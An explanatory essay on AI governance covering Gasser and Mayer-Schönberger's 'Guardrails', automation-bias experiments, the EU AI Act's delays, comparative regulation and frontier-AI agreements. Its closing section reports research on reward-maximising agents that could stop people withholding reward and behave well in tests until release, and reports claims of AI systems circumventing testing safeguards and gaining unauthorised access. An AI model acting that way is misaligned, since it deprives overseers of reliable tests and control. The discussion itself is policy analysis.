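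The new rule leaves pilots less room for judgement, which fits poorly with the book's preference for flexible guardrails. It is still a guardrail, because a pilot can physically disobey it. The learning principle is harder to apply to a danger that is both new and irreversible, because there is no earlier accident or near miss to study. Keeping options open helps in such cases, but the principle does not specify how much benefit a government should give up to do so.

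### Self-restraint and four cases

The Berkman Klein Center counts four design principles in its announcement, probably because it includes self-restraint, which has a chapter of its own. Rule-makers can go wrong by trying to cover every context or by ignoring context. Very detailed rules are hard to follow without a large legal department. YouTube's Content ID, which the chapter also covers, ignores context. It can match uploaded videos to a database of copyrighted works, but whether a clip is lawful under the American doctrine of fair use depends on its purpose and context.

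The book also discusses Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged in September 1983 that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Obeying the machine would have saved lives at Überlingen but might have started a war in Petrov's case, so always trusting one over the other, human or machine, doesn't work as a general rule.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger then describe four arrangements that they consider innovative:

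- **Computer emergency response teams.** These teams warn organisations about cyberattacks and help them recover, mostly by sharing information rather than giving orders.
- **The Volta river.** In 1998 low water caused a power crisis in Ghana, which depended on a dam downstream of Burkina Faso. The countries of the river basin later agreed on a convention and a joint authority.
- **The Global Network Initiative.** Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Internet companies, human rights groups and academics then agreed on principles for handling such demands, with independent assessments of the companies.
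- **Wikipedia.** Volunteers write and revise the encyclopedia's rules themselves. One dispute, over whether to write "the Beatles" or "The Beatles", went to formal mediation.

In all four examples, people affected by the rules help to make them and can change them later. But the examples were chosen, so they can't show how often this works. Changing the rules later also won't help a dissident whose data a company has already handed over, whereas little was at stake when Wikipedia's volunteers argued about a capital letter.

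Technology fits this scheme if it supports people's choices. Creative Commons, for instance, offers copyright licences both as legal texts and in a form that computers can read, so authors can choose which uses to permit and search engines can find the works. The book also mentions explanations of automated decisions that tell a refused applicant what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. The applicant can then contest the decision or try again, both of which are harder with only a score.

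### Do people keep their own judgement?

A guardrail leaves the decision to a person, but that does little good if the person simply accepts what the machine recommends. Mayer-Schönberger expressed this fear in his talk, using the example of a Korean airliner whose pilots had forgotten how to land manually. He probably meant the Asiana Airlines plane that crashed in San Francisco in 2013. Boye's summary describes an automatic landing, but the Asiana crew was flying a visual approach and wrongly expected the automatic throttle to maintain the plane's speed, which is still a case of relying too much on automation.

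Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the same fear experimentally in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. One group worked alone, while the other could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident-sounding wrong one.

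In an experiment with 359 people solving puzzles, participants followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The second figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people get these puzzles wrong without any help. Still, the small gap between the figures suggests that participants were bad at telling good advice from bad.

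Another of their experiments, with 450 people, is relevant to the learning principle. Half of the participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half, PsyPost reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. And someone choosing a career or a medical treatment may wait years for feedback, or never get it.

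People do not always defer completely to AI. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees with workplace pension plans first chose an investment portfolio and then received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. Afterward, 81% changed their portfolios, but only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices. One possible reason is that they had already formed their own view. If so, asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's would be a simple guardrail, though the experiment did not test this.

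### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that guardrails are the wrong model for AI regulation. They define a regulatory guardrail as a fixed rule that keeps a technology on a set course, such as a ban on facial recognition. They say AI is too varied and changes too fast for such rules, and that regulators know less about it than developers do. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable will not prevent discrimination if a system can infer much the same thing from postcodes.

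Their alternative is management-based regulation, which would require each firm to identify the risks of its own systems, plan how to reduce them, test and monitor the results, and keep records for auditors. They cite evidence that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan for pollution prevention, and that food safety planning rules reduced illness. They admit that some firms will do the paperwork without trying to reduce risks, so outsiders have to check. They would also keep fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm.

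Coglianese and Crum cite "Guardrails" as an example of using the word for regulatory controls on AI, but Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger use it much more broadly. A law that makes managers plan for risks and leaves the choice of measures to them would be a guardrail in the book's sense. The two proposals are therefore largely compatible, and both value rules that can adapt. But the book's definition covers both a leash and the thing a leash is supposed to replace, so it is not much help in choosing between them.

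A leash also works only if the person holding it is attentive. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person supposed to monitor it was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum use the crash to argue that the firm should have planned and tested better, but it is also evidence against relying on a human supervisor, as both their proposal and the book do.

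### Reviews

Bryson reviewed *Guardrails* very favourably in *Science*, calling it "short, fascinating, and readable" and praising its clarity about how the parts of governance relate to AI. In her blog post, she used its principles to criticise a wider trend of companies, and sometimes governments, turning limits into inflexible code.

Kirkus Reviews called *Guardrails* "a dense, complex read" for an academic audience and warned that anyone hoping for a single model of regulation would be disappointed. Berkey likewise wrote that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger do not provide the ultimate answer. They had already said in their first chapter that they don't aim to offer a detailed blueprint. That is reasonable for a book about principles, but it makes the book less helpful to an official who has to decide about the speed chip, because the principles support different choices and the book does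 not rank them.

Berkey also told family doctors that the argument should reassure them because their jobs are secure. This does not follow, because Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger argue that people should keep making important decisions, not that hospitals will let them.

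## Comparing and connecting national AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Nine months before "Guardrails" came out, the journal *Science* invited Gasser to explain what the EU's planned AI law might mean for researchers, according to TUM. The European Parliament had just adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and still had to negotiate the final text with the member states and the European Commission. In the editorial, Gasser (2023) called the draft groundbreaking and the most ambitious framework to date for developing and using AI. He told AI researchers to "brace for impact" and expected the law to have effects well beyond Europe.

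### The AI Act since the editorial

The final Act, published in July 2024, spares researchers some of that impact because it exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. EuroTech Universities, an alliance of technical universities, said many researchers were pleased with the exemption. It no longer applies once a system is put to practical use. For example, a university lab can build a system that reads X-rays for a study without following the Act, but the Act applies if a hospital then uses the system to diagnose patients.

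The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the rest followed in August 2026, but by then the EU had amended the Act to postpone its central part, the high-risk rules. In areas such as hiring and education, these will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2028.

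The amendment also simplifies the obligations of smaller organisations and bans more AI uses, such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. Without standards, it has to work out for itself what a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy means. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date.

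In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and a later deadline does not change that. She is right that the delay leaves most of these requirements in place. But the missing standards show only that nobody had finished translating the requirements into engineering terms, not that the requirements are excessive.

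### Four spectrums

In March 2024 Gasser finished *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, a longer comparison of AI rules around the world that appeared in 2025 in a book on AI and science. He treats all the laws, standards and principles on AI as one "normative field" and does not try to judge which country has the best approach. Instead, he offers four spectrums for comparing the rules. The table applies them to the EU's approach and to the one the British government described in a 2023 white paper.

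| Spectrum | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral or horizontal | Mostly horizontal: one law for many uses, plus rules for some sectors | Sectoral: existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields |
| Soft or hard law | Hard law, with technical standards for the details | Guidance, with binding law in some sectors |
| Outcomes or procedures | Procedures: classify the risk, then take the prescribed steps | Outcomes: look at what AI is likely to do in a specific application |
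| Principles or rules | Detailed rules | Five general principles |

The first three rows follow Gasser's placements, and the last follows from the two texts. For example, the AI Act lists software for sorting job applications as high-risk and sets out what a company must do before selling it. In Britain, the company has to work out how existing equality and data protection law applies to its product.

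Gasser's spectrum of outcomes and procedures is the least convincing. He first contrasts outcomes with procedures, but in his conclusion he contrasts them with "risk-based" approaches, which are not the same as procedures. The AI Act also sets some outcomes, such as accuracy, alongside its procedures.

The spectrum from sectoral to horizontal rules has no clear place for laws that cover one technology in every sector, such as China's 2023 measures on generative AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which cites Gasser's work on interoperability, instead separates rules about technologies from rules about applications. It places China and the United States in the technology group and finds both kinds of rule in the EU, Canada and Brazil. This distinction is more useful than the spectrum for classifying recent American state laws on the most advanced models.

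### Four purposes, and a count of bills

Gasser also looks for purposes that recur in different countries' rules. He took this method from the Swedish legal theorist Anna Christensen, who studied patterns across many norms instead of comparing them one by one. Some AI rules protect established rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. Some protect established positions, including copyright owners' income and workers' jobs. Some help markets function, for instance by letting AI products move freely within the EU. Others promote innovation.

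Gasser added innovation himself and left out just distribution, a pattern in Christensen's own scheme, although who gains and who loses from AI is a large part of the political debate. The four purposes are also so broad that most AI laws serve all of them. Gasser notes that the AI Act mentions innovation nearly thirty times, but a word count is weak evidence of how much a law promotes it.

Gasser found more agreement on methods than on substance. Many governments sort AI by risk, rely on technical standards, and set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision and relaxed rules. They differ in what they count as AI, how strongly they protect individual rights, and who enforces the rules. A person harmed by an AI system had firmer legal rights under the EU's laws than under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mainly instructed government agencies.

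In a study with Kerstin Vokinger and David Schneider, Gasser compared the United States and Europe more systematically. They sorted several hundred proposed, rejected and enacted AI laws and regulations from a seven-year period by the constraining, enabling and levelling functions that Gasser had used for cloud computing. Both sides had a mixture, but the American measures were more often enabling. Gasser's chapter, which describes the study as a manuscript under review, gives no figures for this difference, so its size is unclear. Because the study includes bills that failed, it is better evidence of what legislators wanted than of the rules companies had to follow. For comparison, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) analysed 129 regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*.

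### Two reference points that disappeared

Gasser used five national or regional initiatives as his main reference points: the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order, China's measures, and bills in Canada and Brazil. In January 2025, before the chapter appeared in print, President Trump rescinded the executive order, and the Canadian bill lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Gasser's summary table gives one example for each of twelve instruments, such as audits, subsidies and bans, and seven of those examples come from the American order or the Canadian bill.

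The instruments still exist, so the table can still be used as a list of options. But the spectrums do not show how easily a government can undo a measure. Biden's order had hundreds of action items and bound federal agencies, yet his successor could cancel it with a signature. The EU needed a new regulation, agreed by the Parliament and the member states, to change some dates.

The American states have since filled part of the gap. By July 2026 they had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). That month Illinois became the first state to require AI labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Gasser had noted that state and local law were part of the American approach, but laws like this one make the earlier description of the United States as enabling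 less reliable.

### Rules that can learn

In his 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser made three proposals. The first is tentative governance, which means writing rules that governments can test, revise and withdraw as evidence comes in. His reasons, as with cloud computing, are fast change and little evidence about which rules work. "We often don't know enough about tomorrow to make lasting decisions today," he writes. A Swiss conference in March 2026 reached a similar conclusion, that AI regulation should "see itself as provisional" (SATW, *Regulating AI*, 2026).

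Gasser adds spaces for controlled experiments to the periodic reviews he had recommended for cloud rules. Regulators can lift a rule for a few companies, watch what happens, and decide whether everyone needs it. The lessons also have to reach the people who write the law. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a chain, from developers testing individual systems up to the European Commission, and argues that technical sandboxes should supply the evidence at the bottom.

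The amended AI Act shows how hard this is. The EU revised its law quickly, within two years, but it changed the high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them, so it learned that companies and standards bodies weren't ready but not whether the rules protect people. Each member state should have a sandbox running by August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply, which leaves very little time to run an experiment, report the results and change a regulation.

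### One risk assessment for two laws

Gasser's second proposal applies the idea of legal interoperability from "Interop" to AI laws. He thinks governments could share parts of their systems, such as tools for assessing risks or effects on human rights, even if they never agree on a single law.

Take the company with the software for sorting job applications, and suppose that it sells to employers in New York City and in the EU. New York's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of such software. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to it from December 2027. One assessment could serve both laws (the applicant numbers are invented):

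1. The company describes the software once, including its purpose, the data it uses and the people it affects.
2. An independent auditor runs it on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It selects 400 men and 300 women, so women's selection rate is 0.75 times men's.
3. In New York, the employer publishes this ratio in a summary of the audit. The city's law sets no minimum, so the employer can go on using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.
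4. In the EU, the company enters the same ratio in its risk management file. It then has to look for the cause, reduce the risk, test again and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company pays for one test and uses it under both laws, but the test has to satisfy the stricter law on every point. New York requires an independent auditor, whereas the AI Act lets providers of hiring software assess themselves. New York also requires results by sex, race and ethnicity. EU law protects people from discrimination by age and disability as well, and restricts the collection of data on ethnicity.

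Countries can agree on a measurement much more easily than on what result is acceptable. Gasser's proposal covers shared measurements and leaves each country to decide what is acceptable. This makes the proposal realistic, but a company with a ratio of 0.75 could still face very different consequences in different countries.

### Capacity, and Gasser's work as an adviser

The third proposal is capacity-building, which means governments should invest in people who can put general principles and legal requirements into practice. In his chapter, Gasser cites research on privacy in the United States and Europe which found that professional culture and the attention of company leaders mattered greatly, whatever approach the law took. He also cites a study of China's rules on generative AI, which found a wide gap between the strict texts and the authorities' willingness to enforce them. He sees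 the late European standards as further evidence, because the EU had a detailed law but lacked the technical groundwork to apply it.

Gasser does some of this work himself. He led the creation of the TUM Think Tank and started TUM's Generative AI Task Force, according to GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. He has served on the Colombian president's commission of AI experts and advises the OECD, UNICEF and UNESCO.

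Gasser's warning against copying another country's law applies directly to Thailand, whose advisory panel he chairs. An early Thai draft decree from 2022 borrowed the EU's risk categories, while a 2023 draft law aimed to promote AI innovation. By Gasser's reasoning, Thailand should take individual tools from abroad and fit them to its own institutions. Outsiders can rarely tell how much an advisory panel influences such a choice.

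### Three responses

Three academics responded to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology's *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. An emeritus computer scientist at Southern Methodist University wanted policymakers to consider indirect effects, citing estimates that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million jobs (from Goldman Sachs) and could use as much energy as the Netherlands by 2027. Gasser's chapter briefly makes a similar point, that rules promoting AI in public administration might harm the environment.

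A Harvard professor praised the call for capacity-building but thought training and disclosure were not enough. Users are unorganised, while companies and governments hear mostly from powerful groups. The professor proposed experimenting with ways to include workers' groups, Indigenous groups and religious organisations in decisions about both the design and regulation of AI. This goes further than Gasser's levelling norms, which mostly give people information. That information could help someone understand a hiring system but would not give them a say in whether an employer uses it.

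The sharpest criticism came from a fellow of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, who suggested that the variety of rules shows a failure to agree as much as an emerging consensus. Gasser had not claimed a consensus on rules, and wrote that a universal strategy was unlikely. But the respondent also asked whether finding patterns in the variety brings anyone closer to governing AI well, and the essay has no good answer. Two governments can both promise "risk-based" regulation, for example, and still disagree about which risks are acceptable.

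### Agreements without the United States and China

In September 2026 a group of national leaders went beyond compatible tools and asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. A day after publication, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

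Britain, France and Japan did sign a narrower agreement in November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits nine governments and nine companies to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could contain testing methods and risk assessments. This is close to Gasser's idea of shared components. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the US government did not, which also fits his view of AI governance as polycentric.

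Gasser also predicted the main obstacle, writing in 2024 that an "AI arms race" between the great powers reduced the chances of rules that everyone accepts and enforces. The United States and China are missing from both lists. A shared evaluation format can work without them for a while, since American companies can join on their own, but an international institution that verifies compliance would have much less to verify if both countries stayed out.

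### How dangerous, and how fast?

Gasser's view of the pace of regulation has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2017 he set aside the subject of killer robots, and he and Almeida wanted to delay specific legislation. By 2023 he welcomed a comprehensive law. In a 2024 essay, he accepts early rules as long as governments can change them.

Gasser writes only briefly about existential risk. The 2024 essay mentions AI's "considerable, even existential, risks" as a concern of policymakers and the public, and adds that machines might take over more and more decisions. He does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. His chapter lists existential risk among the problems that outright bans typically address, but does not explain when a ban would be justified.

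In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider AI agents that plan over long periods to maximise a reward. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could secure its reward by stopping people from withholding it. Such an agent may recognise a test in a safe, closed environment and behave well until its release, while a test in a realistic environment is dangerous because the agent could do real damage. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability, and should monitor the resources needed to build them.

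The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents make it harder to trust a good test result, though they don't show that any system plans to escape human control. Doubt about test results is a serious difficulty for tentative governance, which depends on trying things out and correcting mistakes. Mandatory testing is still worthwhile because a failure reveals a danger, but a pass is much weaker evidence.

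Gasser's approach could accommodate a ban if lawmakers treated it as provisional. They would prohibit the most dangerous kind of agent first and relax the rule once researchers had found a reliable way to test such agents. With hiring software, they could start by allowing it under supervision and tighten the rules if audits found discrimination. Both would count as tentative governance, but Gasser does not say how a government should choose between starting with a ban and starting with supervised use.
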